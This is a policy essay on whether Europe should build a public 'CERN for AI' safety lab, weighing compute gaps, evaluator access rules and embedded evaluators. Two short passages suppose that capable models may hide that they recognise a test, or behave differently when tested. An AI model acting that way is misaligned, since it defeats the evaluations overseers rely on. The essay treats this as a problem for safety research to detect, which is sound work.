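People use "CERN for AI" to describe institutions with very different purposes. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) reviews CERN's history and identifies five concepts behind the phrase. It proposes using Porter's five forces, a model from business strategy, to compare their value and the difficulty of organising them.

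Michael Porter's model explains how much a firm can earn in an industry by looking at its existing rivals, possible newcomers, substitutes for its product, and the bargaining power of its suppliers and customers. A lab that wants influence rather than profit can ask similar questions. The application below is not RAND's:

- Rivals: companies' safety teams and the UK institute already publish good methods, so the lab should work on problems they neglect.
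- Newcomers: a small group can invent a useful test on an open model. That might reduce the lab's prestige, but it would be good for safety.
- Substitutes: governments could fund grants instead, as the Alignment Project does.
- Suppliers: the lab needs chips and, unless it trains its own models, access to other people's. The companies that supply this access are the ones it hopes to influence, so they can refuse.
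- Customers: the methods are for a handful of large developers, who can ignore them. They have less freedom to do so if the AI Office treats a method as state of the art.

On this analysis, the lab's biggest problem is getting models, which it can solve by training its own or securing access to the companies' models.

### The case that Europe is too far behind

Sceptics doubt that a European lab could train models good enough to matter. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a joint report from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, estimates that European AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The Paris Peace Forum gives the same share for the EU, compared with about 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

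Negele and colleagues also conclude that Europe's main strategic levers give it limited influence, and that its governments know too little about frontier AI progress. They consider it plausible that AI will match people at most economically useful cognitive work between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Still, they think Europe could "shape global norms for safe and ethical AI" if it secured enough computing power, data, talent and capital. But they make a modest recommendation, that the Commission President order a preparedness report modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness.

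The lag matters for safety research because some faults may appear only in the most capable models. Suppose models above a certain level of capability learn to hide that they have recognised a test, so the lab's method stops working. If a leading company built such a model in January, a lab a year behind would not meet the problem until the following January. By then the company might have released two more models, and any solution the lab published would address a fault that was at least a year old.

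A lab in this position would also have little leverage over other developers. Nobody needs its approval to sell a model, and even if EuroHPC attached safety conditions to public computing time, the leading companies could use their own data centres. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, would address this by merging many companies' and countries' efforts into a single CERN for AI. Its stated purpose is secure and safe development, and its lead over other developers would give it time for safety work.

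Some sceptics would do without big computers altogether. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes an institute with about 14 resident scholars and $12 million a year. It would follow the example of RAND in the early Cold War, where researchers developed ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability that later made it possible to govern nuclear weapons. AI governance may well need better concepts, and this is a cheap way to look for them. But researchers need access to a particular model to find out whether it behaves differently when someone is testing it.

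### Access instead of ownership

The lab doesn't need to have trained the model it studies, though. To look for the pattern that shows a model has recognised a test, the lab has to record the model's internal activity during tests and ordinary work. It could develop the method on open models and then check it on a company's newest model.

The Code already provides for some of this. Signatories have to give adequate access to outside evaluators who examine a model before release. Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internal activations and to a version with as few safeguards as possible. The European Commission considers 20 business days a suitable minimum for most of these evaluations.

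After release, signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and its written reasoning. They normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The exception for similar models applies here too. Signatories set the criteria for selecting evaluators, and they may offer access only through a programming interface, which is of little use to interpretability researchers.

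On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down. He proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed his call, according to an opinion piece by the campaign group Eumans in Eunews.

This weakens the sceptics' case considerably. A researcher from a public lab who worked inside Anthropic could try the method on a new model months before its release, even if the public lab had never trained anything larger than 7 billion parameters. The lab would then be studying the faults of current models. Anthropic would probably be more willing to host the lab's researchers if the lab had no competing product. A public lab that trained a commercial frontier model could therefore lose the access that would most help its safety research.

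The offer is limited because a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can also choose them, restrict what they publish or dismiss them. Eumans notes that, as Amodei acknowledges, companies still decide what the public sees. A lab that wants to set norms needs the right to publish its methods more than the right to publish results, because it could keep Anthropic's test scores confidential and still tell every other developer how to run the test.

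Von der Leyen responded that Europe would work with partners such as Canada and the United Kingdom on model evaluation, verification and early warning, and that she would invite the frontier companies to discuss how the EU could support them. She also said that Europe had to "massively boost our computing capacity" to stay in the race. Eumans takes this as proof that the Commission still thinks like a competitor. Eumans would prefer many smaller, open models on shared public infrastructure, with €100 billion of EU investment between 2027 and 2032. But Europe could also use more computing power for purposes other than catching up with American companies, such as testing the largest open models or doing the many small training runs that alignment research needs.

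An evaluator embedded in a company can examine a finished model, but no company will let her retrain it 20 times to find out which step caused a fault. A public lab would have to run such experiments on its own models. Small models may be enough, because researchers can deliberately produce many faults in them. But if the worst faults arise only in the largest training runs, the case for a public frontier model becomes much stronger.
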